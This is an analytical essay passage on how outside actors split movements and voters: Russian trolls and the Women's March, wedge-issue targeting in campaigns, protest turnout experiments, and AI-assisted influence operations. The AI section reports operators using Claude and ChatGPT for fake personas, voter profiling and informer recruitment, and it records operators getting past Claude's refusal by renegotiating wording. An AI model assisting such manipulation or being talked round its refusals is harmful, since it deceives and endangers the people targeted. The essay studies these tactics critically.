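The organizers had serious disputes of their own. Vanessa Wruble, a Jewish organizer, was forced out early on. She says this followed tense conversations with the co-chairs Tamika Mallory and Carmen Perez about the role of Jews in structural racism, but Mallory and Perez dispute her account. There was also friction over organization. In January 2018, a year after the first march and before the movement's worst crisis, the feminist writer Robin Morgan discussed newspaper reports of fractures in its plans in *Different Drummers, One March*.

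That crisis began when Mallory attended an annual gathering of the Nation of Islam, whose leader, Louis Farrakhan, is notorious for antisemitic statements. She said she did not share his views on Jews but refused to disavow him, because women in his organization had supported her after the murder of her son's father. Sarsour and Perez stood by her. Progressive groups began to keep their distance from all three, and some called on the co-chairs to resign.

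By the march's anniversary in January 2019, the split was public. New York had two women's marches that year, as Taylor (2019) describes in *Turning the Women's March into a Mass Movement Was Never Going to Be Easy*. Women's March Inc., the national organization, held one, and the Women's March Alliance, which had planned the city's marches in the two previous years, held the other. Two national networks were coordinating marches elsewhere. Three of the four co-chairs stepped down later in 2019 and said they had long planned to.

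Russian accounts tried to exploit the Farrakhan affair, posting about it 10 or 20 times a day in the spring of 2018, but Barry found no evidence that they were a main driver of the conversation. Twitter suspended 3,841 IRA accounts that summer, and the archive of their posts ends then, so little is known about what Russians may have written while the rival marches were forming.

An opinion article from JNS, a Jewish news agency, argues that the leaders' antisemitism broke up the march and that the trolls merely repeated what the press had already reported about Sarsour. The article is polemical and ignores the posts that were false, such as the claim that she supported the Islamic State. But its explanation of the split is more convincing than one that blames the trolls. Mallory's choice to attend the gathering, her refusal to disavow Farrakhan and her colleagues' loyalty to her are enough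 to explain why Jewish members and progressive groups pulled away, and they didn't need Russian accounts to learn about any of it.

Shireen Mitchell, a technology analyst who has studied Russian interference in Black online discussions, sees a larger role for the trolls. She argues that their early posts helped a small crack later become a "valley". The posts may have left the coalition less able to survive the Farrakhan affair a year later, but no one has compared the coalition with a similar one that the trolls left alone.

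### Two studies that found no change in opinion

Two groups of researchers have tested whether IRA accounts changed the people who came across them. In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact on the Political Attitudes and Behaviors of American Twitter Users in Late 2017*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans twice, about a month apart, and matched their answers to their Twitter activity. Nearly a fifth had interacted with an IRA account, but these interactions made up only about 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets. The researchers found no substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. Those who interacted with the accounts already had strong interests in politics and mostly followed people who agreed with them. Few respondents interacted with the accounts between the two surveys, so the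 study could have missed a modest effect.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues measured what 1,496 Americans could have seen from April to October 2016, rather than what they reacted to. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw far more of the posts than Democrats did. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

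Together these studies are good evidence that the IRA did not change many ordinary users' political opinions. They are much weaker evidence about its effect on the Women's March. The surveys by Eady and colleagues ended before the march took place, and those by Bail and colleagues came before the Farrakhan affair. Neither study measured whether people would march again or whether they trusted the organizers. A survey of 1,500 Twitter users is also unlikely to include any of the few dozen people who had to decide whether to keep working with Sarsour. Harassment could have worn down a leader, or ten partner organizations could have withdrawn to avoid trouble, without changing average opinion on Twitter.

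Operators may not be trying to change opinions. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce a Clemson University study that followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. The Russian campaign behind the stories mostly tries to influence what people talk about. This alone could harm a movement, because leaders who spend a month answering questions about one co-chair have less time to organize.

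But the gaps in the surveys don't prove damage. Every movement has leaders whose private decisions no survey covers, so the same reasoning would make any hostile message look effective. Evidence of harm would be something like a partner group that left over a false story started by Russian accounts, or minutes of a meeting that such a story derailed. Barry's article has no example of either. Sarsour learned that the Russian government had targeted her only when a reporter told her, five years after the march. The Russian posts probably added to the abuse she received, and so to the strain on people around her, but the march would very likely have divided without them.

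Exaggerating the Russians' part also does harm. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, told Barry that people who overstate an influence operation's power also serve its purpose. Many Black women had real complaints about white feminism, and organizers who suspected a troll behind every complaint would have given their own members a reason to leave.

### AI as a cheaper way to write

The IRA paid people to write its posts. Operators can now use a language model instead, and most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns this saving. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the analytics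 firm Graphika, also found that campaigns were producing material faster and on a larger scale. Much of the output was what Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call "AI slop", although researchers had expected AI to make the campaigns more sophisticated as well.

Companies that develop AI models see some of this work as it happens. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and the local people they hired apparently did not know who employed them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

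The Russians seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that they sometimes took credit in these reports for events they had not caused. The FBI's field offices did much the same. One claim, however, had some support. The operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entry. Bandera is a wedge issue between Ukrainians and Poles, and the operators raised it indirectly, through the press. OpenAI found that planted stories generally spread further than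 posts from fake accounts.

Covert accounts can also join a movement without trying to split it. In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to produce comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans were already making this complaint, and OpenAI found no sign that the posts reached a wide audience. Exposing the accounts may hurt the real campaigners more than the posts did, because the campaigners' opponents can now call them dupes of China.

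The case most relevant to splitting coalitions comes from Kenya. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of its assistant, Claude, between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a user who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Some claimed that the United Opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. Supporters who believed this might have given up on the coalition because they expected others to. But the tweets circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers, and Anthropic concluded that they reached no real people. The same user also advertised shops this way.

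Other customers wanted material for several audiences. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, sometimes rewriting one story in opposite political directions for different readers. In Malaysia, a commercial platform combined census data with millions of voter records to identify the most sensitive issues of race, religion and royalty in each of the country's 222 constituencies. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude refused some of the work, including after recognizing one document as political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and continued. Both campaigns tailored content to groups, as the IRA had, with far fewer staff. Neither found much of a real audience before Anthropic shut down their Claude accounts.

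### AI in conversations with individuals

Documents leaked in 2025 suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson discussed the documents on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They described a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles of people and creates convincing personas to approach them. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to be able to do, but weaker evidence of what it sent to anyone, and they don't show how people responded.

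Two of Anthropic's cases went beyond planning. One involved people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, an exiled opposition group. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn to imitate him, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran from about 52,000 archived messages. They also sorted people by city, age, occupation, political leaning and arrest history. The operation attacked both the Iranian government and monarchists, who also oppose the regime.

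This operation tailored messages to individuals and avoided a weakness of the forged letter. The Panthers who grew suspicious of the FBI's letters couldn't question the author. Someone who doubts a message from a friend's account can ask about it, and an AI that has read thousands of the friend's posts may well give a convincing answer. The contacts could still have phoned the activist. But the operation did not tailor everything, and at one point it sent the same fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

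The other case concerned Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. An operator working in line with the Chinese government's priorities fed Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped pick out people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause, and the operator noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Claude then drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak, and translated the replies as they came in. The operator aimed to pay people for information about Uyghur units. The FBI and the Stasi built informer networks as a first step toward splitting movements, and with Claude's help one person could attempt to build one.

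Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to inform, or whether the conversations in Iran changed anybody's loyalties. Developers see messages being written but seldom see what happens afterwards. They also choose notable cases to publish and can't observe operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so nobody can tell from their reports how common such tailoring is. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta (2026) similarly writes that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns in general, but that it is still uncertain whether these campaigns move public opinion.

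## Targeted advertising and wedge issues in elections

Election campaigns can try to divide their opponents' supporters openly and legally. Researchers can measure the results much better than they can for similar efforts by the FBI or the Internet Research Agency, because officials record who voted and a campaign can withhold its messages from a random group of voters and later compare them with everyone else.

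A party's voters are a loose coalition that acts together only by voting for the same candidate. Most of them have never met, they vote in secret, and they can leave without telling anyone. A Democrat who opposes abortion can vote Republican or stay home. In a two-candidate race, switching changes the margin by two votes, and staying home changes it by one.

### How campaigns find and reach wedge voters

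Hillygus and Shields (2008), in *The Persuadable Voter*, argued that many of the people a presidential campaign can win over are partisans who disagree with their own party on an issue they care about, such as environmentalist Republicans, rather than ignorant or indifferent voters. Political scientists call these partisans cross-pressured. According to the University of Arkansas' *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*, Hillygus and Shields estimated that cross-pressured partisans made up about 25 percent of voters in 2004, and independents another 9 percent. A wedge campaign only needs to get these partisans to think about that one issue when they decide how to vote, instead of the many on which they agree with their party. It doesn't need to change their opinions.

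To target voters, a campaign starts with the states' lists of registered voters, which became much easier to use after a federal law led states to digitize them. It adds consumer data, such as magazine subscriptions and credit card purchases, and estimates each person's views. In Michigan in 2004, George W. Bush's campaign divided likely voters into dozens of segments, including "tax and terrorism moderates" and "terrorism and health care Democrats". It told each segment that an issue its members cared about was one of Bush's top priorities.

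Hillygus and Shields collected the mail that voters received in the last three weeks of that campaign. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Candidates emphasize hot-button issues* (2008), Bush and his opponent John Kerry raised about 75 different issues in this mail and took positions they would never have expressed on television. Wedge issues were almost absent from the television advertisements. Independents and weak partisans, who were the most likely to defect, were also the most likely to get mail about wedge issues.

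Mail let campaigns send different messages to different voters, which Richard Nixon had been largely unable to do in 1972. His opposition to busing, which meant sending children to schools in other neighbourhoods to end segregation, appealed to white Southerners. But campaigns were still mostly national, so he had to say much the same thing in Michigan.

Some wedge issues work well in public. At the 2004 Democratic convention, Ronald Reagan's son spoke in favour of stem cell research, hoping to attract the many Republicans who supported it. A campaign needs to send its message privately mainly when the issue would also offend its own supporters.

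### Do wedge issues make voters defect?

In surveys from 2000 and 2004, Hillygus and Shields found that cross-pressured voters were more likely than other partisans to start out undecided, change their minds and vote for the other party. They defected more often after conventions and debates, and in the battleground states where the candidates campaigned hardest. The issue that divided Democrats also changed with the Republicans' message. Disagreement with their party about race better predicted which white Democrats would defect when Nixon turned against busing, and disagreement on moral issues became a stronger predictor when Republicans later emphasized abortion and gay rights.

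Effective wedge campaigning would produce this pattern, but the surveys don't show which voters saw which messages. The political scientist John Sides raised further doubts in a review on the site Good Authority. Voters may have defected because they disliked the candidate or the government's record. Hillygus and Shields estimated that 2.8 million people in 16 battleground states switched parties in 2004, far more than Bush's margin of 200,000 votes there. But they didn't separate Democrats who switched from Republicans who did, and equal numbers would have canceled out. Overall, 89 percent of Democrats voted for Kerry and 93 percent of Republicans for Bush. By Sides's calculation, partisans were just as loyal in battleground states as elsewhere, perhaps because campaigns also use targeted mail to keep their own voters.

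A randomized experiment avoids some of these problems. *Cross-Pressure and Voting Behavior* reports one that Endres and Panagopoulos ran during Kentucky's 2015 election for governor. The Democrat wanted to keep Kynect, the state's health insurance exchange, and the Republican wanted to abolish it. About ten days before the election, an automated telephone survey of 23,848 voters found 3,174 partisans who disagreed with their own party's candidate about Kynect. Endres and Panagopoulos reminded all of these partisans to vote, some by phone and some by postcard. They also told about half of each group, chosen at random, where the candidates stood on Kynect.

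Right after hearing the candidates' positions over the phone, people were 7.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the other party. In a survey after the election, the difference had shrunk to 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The postcards had no clear effect on whom people said they had voted for.

Official records suggest that some people stayed home instead. In the full telephone sample, turnout was an estimated 2.8 points lower among those who had heard the positions. Among people whose age and gender matched the voter file, it was 8.1 points lower in the telephone group and 4.2 points lower in the postcard group. Endres and Panagopoulos call the evidence mixed. Only the 8.1-point drop is statistically convincing, and they had not planned the matched comparisons in advance. Still, hardly any of these voters had said they were more likely to abstain,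 so a survey of intentions alone would have missed the drop. The message was true and neutral, and Endres and Panagopoulos worried that even this kind of information could discourage voting.

Endres later found a similar pattern in a real campaign. *Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior* (2020) used contact records from Republican Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign in two battleground states. Democrats the campaign had contacted about an issue on which they agreed with Romney were less likely to support Barack Obama, more likely to abstain, and more likely to vote for Romney. However, the campaign didn't choose these people at random and may have picked Democrats who were already wavering.

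Together, these studies make it likely that a message about a real disagreement can weaken some voters' loyalty to their party, at least for a few days. But none of them compared a tailored wedge message with a generic attack on the same candidate.

### When an appeal reaches the wrong person

Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, made a comparison of this kind, though for promises to groups rather than wedge issues. Their working paper, *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011), describes one of the experiments in full. In October 2010, they told 2,500 Americans about a fictional candidate for Congress named Williams. For each person, they randomly made Williams a Democrat or Republican and had him promise to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. People then rated how likely they were to vote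 for him, from 0 to 100. Most Americans consider themselves middle class, so that promise served as the generic message.

In the experiment, Williams scored close to 50 when he promised to work for the middle class, and usually about 30 when he named a narrower group. Members of the narrower groups mostly didn't score him higher for it either. Latinos and union members showed no clear preference for the promise aimed at them, but each group made up only about 7 percent of the sample, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

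Born-again Christians, by contrast, were more than 20 points more likely to support a Republican Williams if he promised to work for religious conservatives rather than the middle class. A Democratic Williams gained nothing with them by making the same promise. Hersh and Schaffner suggest that born-again Christians didn't assume every Republican shared their priorities, so they learned something new from the promise. Union members may already have assumed that a Democrat would support them.

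People outside the targeted group were the larger problem for Williams. In a later experiment, non-Latinos who saw an appeal to Latinos rated him 25 points lower than those who saw the generic message, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*. Campaigns often send such appeals to the wrong people. Hersh estimated that a quarter of the people whom campaigns target as Latino don't identify that way. When he looked himself up in a campaign database, he was listed as an unmarried Protestant, though he is married and Jewish.

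If a quarter of a targeted mailing goes to the wrong people, and each of them likes the candidate 25 points less, the other recipients must like him more than 8 points better for the mailing to beat a generic one. Most of the appeals Hersh and Schaffner tested would fail this test, and they concluded that the losses among mistargeted voters were large enough to erase the gains from targeting. The Republican appeal to religious conservatives passes. By the working paper's estimates, Williams gained about 23 points among born-again Christians and lost about 30 among other people, so the appeal would beat a generic mailing unless more than about 43 percent of it reached the wrong people.

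The penalty is probably smaller in real elections. People knew only two things about Williams, so a promise to another group mattered a lot. When Romney's campaign mistakenly contacted Democrats about issues on which they disagreed with him, Endres found little effect on how they voted.

A sender who tells rival factions different things takes a greater risk than Williams did. Williams only left people out, whereas an employer who promises the same limited money to both the day shift and the night shift has lied to at least one of them. Recipients can discover the lie by comparing messages, even if the employer's list contains no errors. If each of 50 workers independently has a 5 percent chance of passing the message on to the other shift, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent.

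But the penalty falls on whoever appears to have sent the message. An opponent who forges a coalition leader's promise to one faction may want the other factions to see it, since they will blame the leader. Hersh and Schaffner's results should therefore matter more to candidates and employers who write in their own names than they would have to the FBI.

### The Trump campaign's "Deterrence" category

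Demobilizing voters takes less persuasion than converting them, since a Democrat who has lost enthusiasm for the Democratic candidate can stay home without considering the Republican. In September 2020, Channel 4 News' *Revealed* (2020) reported that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had kept a list of people it hoped would stay home. The British broadcaster had obtained the campaign's database, which covered almost 200 million Americans. In 16 battleground states, an algorithm had sorted millions of voters into eight groups so that the campaign could show them tailored ads. One group was called "Deterrence", and Trump's chief data scientist later described its members as people the campaign "hope don't show up to vote".

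The list included 3.5 million Black Americans. Black people made up 32 percent of Georgia's population but 61 percent of its Deterrence group, and 5.4 percent of Wisconsin's population but 17 percent of its Deterrence group. Channel 4 News reported the next month that the list included almost 700,000 of Florida's Black voters, or 40 percent of them.

Brad Parscale, the 2016 campaign's digital director, had earlier said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that it ran no campaigns targeting African Americans. After the broadcast, Trump's re-election campaign called the report "fake news", and an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material, according to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020).

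Channel 4 News had some evidence against these denials. Cambridge Analytica, a data company that worked for the campaign, wrote in a confidential document that the campaign had targeted African Americans with a video of Hillary Clinton using the phrase "super predators", which Channel 4 News described as a reference to Black youths. The campaign spent $55,000 on this in Georgia alone. But the same footage aired on television 402 times in October 2016, so many people outside the target group saw it, and the message was not very personalized.

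The document doesn't show that the campaign chose the video's audience from the Deterrence list. A campaign might also keep such a list to avoid reminding its opponent's supporters to vote. The ads would help show how the campaign used the list, but Facebook had no public archive of political ads in 2016, and many ads disappeared from users' feeds once the campaign stopped paying for them. Without records from Facebook or the campaign, outsiders can't tell what people on the list saw.

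It is even harder to know whether the ads kept anyone from voting. Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years, but Obama, the first Black president, had been on the ballot in the previous two elections. The leaked files are good evidence that the campaign wanted certain people to stay home, and Cambridge Analytica's document is fair evidence that it showed Black voters a discouraging video, but neither is evidence that the ads reduced turnout.

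### An experiment on two million voters

The best estimate of the effect of such advertising comes from a campaign by Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit that spent $8.9 million on online ads against Trump and for Joe Biden in the eight months before the 2020 election. Acronym kept a random group of voters in five battleground states from seeing any of its ads. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) used official records to see who had voted.

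Acronym chose people whose support for Trump it had modeled at between 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, most of whom did not follow politics closely. The analysis covered 1,711,547 people assigned to receive the ads and 287,735 in a control group. Acronym showed an average of 754 ads to each person it reached. Many of the ads were ordinary news stories that Acronym paid to promote.

The ads had practically no effect on overall turnout. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.06 percentage points, and the data rule out an average change of more than about a third of a point in either direction. But turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by an estimated 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The fall among Trump leaners is no larger than its standard error, so by itself it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the 0.7-point gap between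 the groups is only modestly stronger (P = 0.036).

In *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced these estimates from the original data. Using a different statistical method, they found larger effects, including a significant average effect, but they didn't think this cast doubt on the original findings.

If the estimate for Trump leaners is right, Acronym had to target more than 300 of them to keep one from voting, which cost roughly $900. The cost per person reached is harder to work out, because Facebook could match only about 60 percent of the voters to accounts and didn't reveal which ones. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads could not plausibly have changed the 2016 result by influencing turnout.

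Among the 3.5 million people on the Deterrence list, a fall of the same 0.3 points would mean about 10,500 fewer votes across 16 states, whereas Trump won Wisconsin alone by almost 23,000. This estimate is rough because Acronym was trying to persuade people rather than keep them home, and an ad aimed at a particular group's grievance might work better. The experiment also left out voters over 55 and couldn't measure whom anyone voted for. Because its comparison group saw none of Acronym's ads, the experiment measured the effect of the whole campaign but couldn't show whether tailoring ads to their audience helped.

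### What carries over to movements

These numbers should not be applied directly to a union or a protest movement. Voters in a national election rarely wait to see whether particular friends will vote, so if an ad keeps one person home, the others mostly vote anyway. In a strike or a march, even a loss of 0.3 percent could matter if it included the people who usually act first.

However, Acronym targeted voters who knew little about politics and were not strongly attached to either candidate. Active members of a movement have usually made up their minds, and they have friends who will ask why they didn't show up. An ad that barely moves an indifferent voter would probably move most active members even less. Members can also compare messages at meetings, so a campaign that makes contradictory promises is more likely to be penalized.

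The method of finding a wedge issue carries over from elections to other collective action better than the size of its effect does. Members of any coalition disagree about something, and someone with enough data can find out who disagrees about what. The Kentucky experiment suggests that just reminding people of such a disagreement can weaken their commitment. The effect on voting intentions faded within days, but even a brief effect may be enough to affect a strike ballot the next morning. It would matter much less to a campaign that lasts for months, unless the opponent kept sending messages.

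A movement may also respond to a wedge issue in ways that a party's voters cannot. Its leaders can meet and agree to set the issue aside, or they can expel people over it, as Newton did, and turn a private disagreement into a public split. Experiments on individual voters can't show which of these will happen.

### AI text conversations in the 2026 midterms

A campaign that mails a wedge message has to guess what the recipient believes. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns began using software to ask voters about their views directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots, built on language models and loaded with campaign-approved material, that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. They record what each voter cares about, and some try to change the voter's mind.

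Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was one of the candidates who used the chatbots. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to let residents block new data centres. He called the chatbots another tool for making people feel "seen and listened to".

*You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports on a September 2026 discussion at Harvard, where the strategists Sara Fagen and Doug Sosnik said that campaigns' use of data to model voters had barely changed since Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. Sosnik expected 2028 to be "the first AI campaign". Fagen, who had worked on Bush's 2004 campaign, predicted that a later campaign would send 20 million people "20 million different campaigns" at the push of a button. They also expected pollsters to test messages on simulated voters, especially in place of people who are hard to reach by phone.

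Asking voters directly could greatly reduce the mistargeting that Hersh and Schaffner warned about. If a Democrat tells a campaign's chatbot that she is angry about her party's energy policy, the campaign doesn't have to infer it from her magazine subscriptions. But the conversation also gives her a written record of the campaign's promises, which she can forward to anyone.

CBS News writes that early research suggests chatbot conversations with voters can work, and researchers have tested persuasive chatbots in experiments. Chatbot records of how many people replied and what they cared about don't show whether anyone voted differently. To find that out, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters untexted and check the official records, as Acronym did.

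It is too early to say whether anyone used these systems in 2026 to divide the other side's voters or keep them home. A campaign could do this by giving the same software different instructions, and each recipient would see only their own conversation. The Deterrence list became public only through a leak, four years after the 2016 election.

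## Protest, surveillance and beliefs about others in Hong Kong, Russia and China

Voters can ignore how many other people will vote, but someone deciding whether to join a protest usually wants to know who else is going. Threshold models assume that people become more willing to join as the expected crowd grows, so an opponent could keep them home by predicting a poor turnout. Economists tested this assumption on students in Hong Kong and found that they became less willing to join when they expected a larger crowd.

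### Guessing how many will march

Britain returned Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, and supporters of democracy used to march through the city on the anniversary. About 500,000 people marched in 2003, and the government withdrew a national security bill. The 2016 march, against the city's Beijing-backed leader, C. Y. Leung, was much smaller. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) used it in *Protests as Strategic Games* to study how people's beliefs about others' turnout affect their own decision to march.

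A week before the march, Cantoni and colleagues asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go. Each student also guessed what percentage of the others in the survey planned to go, and earned a small bonus for a good guess. The day before the march, the researchers reminded a random two thirds of the students of their guesses and told them the true figure, 17 percent. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the three surveys.

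The average guess was 15.8 percent, close to the truth, but individual guesses varied widely, so the same true sentence had opposite effects on different students. It raised the share of students expected to actually march by about 4.5 percentage points among the 873 who had guessed too low, and lowered it by about 9.5 points among the 361 who had guessed too high. The table shows how many of them marched, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

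| Original guess | Not told the figure | Told that 17% planned to march |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to go than they had expected, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, because one person's participation makes others less inclined to take part.

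Only 37 of the students marched, so these percentages depend on very few people. If three more of the 113 students in the bottom left cell had gone, the effect among those who guessed too high would have shrunk from 6.4 points to 3.7. The 2.1-point fall among those who guessed too low is significant only at the 10 percent level. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions, and the effect was largest among students whose guesses were furthest from 17 percent, which would be an odd pattern to get by chance. The students also don't seem to have been trying to please the researchers, since they would then probably have reported doing whatever they had just heard was popular.

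Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result, with some evidence for each. Students may have thought the march needed a certain number of people to show that the movement was still strong, so those who expected plenty of others felt free to stay home, like Olson's farmer. They also believed that a larger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a crackdown. Finally, going to a small march shows one's friends more commitment than going to a large one. The students who marched after learning that fewer would come had more strongly antiauthoritarian friends than the other marchers.

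An opponent who told such students that nobody was coming might therefore increase turnout. Telling them that the march would be enormous and that nobody would miss them could work better, and it would be harder to recognize as hostile because organizers also make optimistic forecasts.

The experiment also shows how much a sender could gain by choosing who gets a message. By the study's estimates, about 34 of the 1,234 students would have marched if nobody had heard the 17 percent figure, and about 38 if everybody had. Only about 15 would have marched if the figure had reached only those who had guessed too low. The message would be true and identically worded in each case, so the gain comes from targeting rather than tailoring. A survey of everyone's reaction to the message would have found almost no average effect.

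To target people this way, the sender has to know what turnout each of them expects. Cantoni and colleagues asked students directly, but an opponent would usually have to infer it from posts or private messages. The message raised participation among students who had guessed too high by three times as much as it lowered participation among the others. If the sender misjudged recipients and more than about a quarter of them had actually guessed too high, the message would increase turnout.

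The result may not hold for other protests. Cantoni and colleagues expect it mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest, where one march is rarely decisive. In an uprising that will either bring down a dictator or end in mass arrests, people may well stay home unless they expect a crowd. Even in Hong Kong, the effect could reverse at a different level of turnout.

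### Marching with classmates

The 17 percent figure was for a group of students who mostly did not know each other. A year later, the same economists and Leonardo Bursztyn studied the effect of people's own classmates. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) examines whether going to one march makes someone go to the next, and whether it matters who else was there.

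The researchers offered a random selection of students HK$350, about US$45, for a five-minute task that would help estimate the size of the July 2017 march. The students could do the task only at the march, but the payment was for the task rather than for marching. The researchers made a similar offer to some of the other students, for reporting on crowding in metro stations the following weekend, to check that the money alone had no effect on protest.

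The researchers also varied how many classmates received the offer to go to the march. They divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study. In some groups nobody or only one student got the offer, while in others half or three quarters did. The analysis covers the 849 students who answered every survey.

In 2017, offering students money to march raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, from a base of about 1 percent. The number of classmates who had the same offer made no difference. Nobody received money for marching the following year, but students who had been offered it in 2017 were still about 5 points more likely to march than those who had not.

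The effect varied widely between groups, and one attendance led to another only for students whose classmates had been invited along with them. Where three quarters of the group had received the offer, the students who got it were about 8 percentage points more likely to march in 2018 than their classmates who didn't. Where half had received it, the difference was about 3 points. Where only one student had received it, that student was, if anything, less likely to march, although this estimate is no longer significant after adjusting for gender.

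These classmates were not necessarily friends beforehand, but some seem to have become friends through the march. In the groups with many offers, students who had received an offer more often reported new or closer friendships with politically active people. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about friendships only after the 2018 march, so some may have begun at that march. Classmates who had received no offer in 2017 did not march more in 2018, which suggests that going together mattered more than hearing about the march afterwards. The students' political opinions did not change in a way that would explain the result.

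Friends also seem to have helped people keep to their plans. In 2018, over 40 percent of students who intended to march did so if they had received the offer in 2017 and three quarters of their group had received it too. In the 2016 experiment, 17 percent of students planned to go, but only 3 percent went.

Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile the two experiments by distinguishing strangers from people one knows. A large crowd of strangers makes one more person less necessary and may make a crackdown more likely. Friends make a march more enjoyable and easier to get to, and they notice who is missing. Telling people that their friends are staying home is therefore more likely to keep them away than telling them that the whole march will be small. An opponent would need to know who each recipient's friends are, and the recipient could easily check a false claim by asking one of them.

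The second experiment brought people together, though, and nobody tested what happens when a message keeps some of them apart. In 2017 the students decided whether to go without much regard to how many classmates had the offer, so an opponent who persuaded half of such a group to stay home would probably not cause the others to stay home that day. But if the effect works the same way in reverse, those who went might make fewer friends there and not return the next year. A study that counted the crowd only once would miss this later drop in turnout.

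### Two networks in Russian cities

People also need somewhere to make plans together. In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in that month's parliamentary election, and many organized on VKontakte (VK), the country's most popular social network. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) compared 625 cities, 133 of which had a protest on the first weekend after the vote.

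Cities with many VK users might have protested more for other reasons, such as having more young people. To isolate VK's effect, Enikolopov and colleagues used the way VK first spread. Its founder, Pavel Durov, launched it in 2006 and invited other students at his university in St Petersburg to join. They brought in friends and relatives from their home towns, so cities that happened to send more students to the university at the same time as Durov had more VK users in 2011. Sending more students a few years earlier or later made no such difference.

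By this method, 10 percent more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK seems to have done this by helping people who were already angry find each other, not by turning people against the government. Of the 133 cities with protests, 87 had public VK groups where people shared the time and place. Posts about politics on VK were mostly neutral or friendly to those in power, and cities with more users gave the ruling party more votes.

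The finding most relevant to private messages concerns Facebook, which protesters also used. Enikolopov and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen social media users in a city belonged to different networks. This chance is 1 − Σsⱼ², where sⱼ is the share of users on network j. It is 0 if everyone uses the same network, 0.18 if 90 percent use one and 10 percent use another, and 0.5 if users split equally between two.

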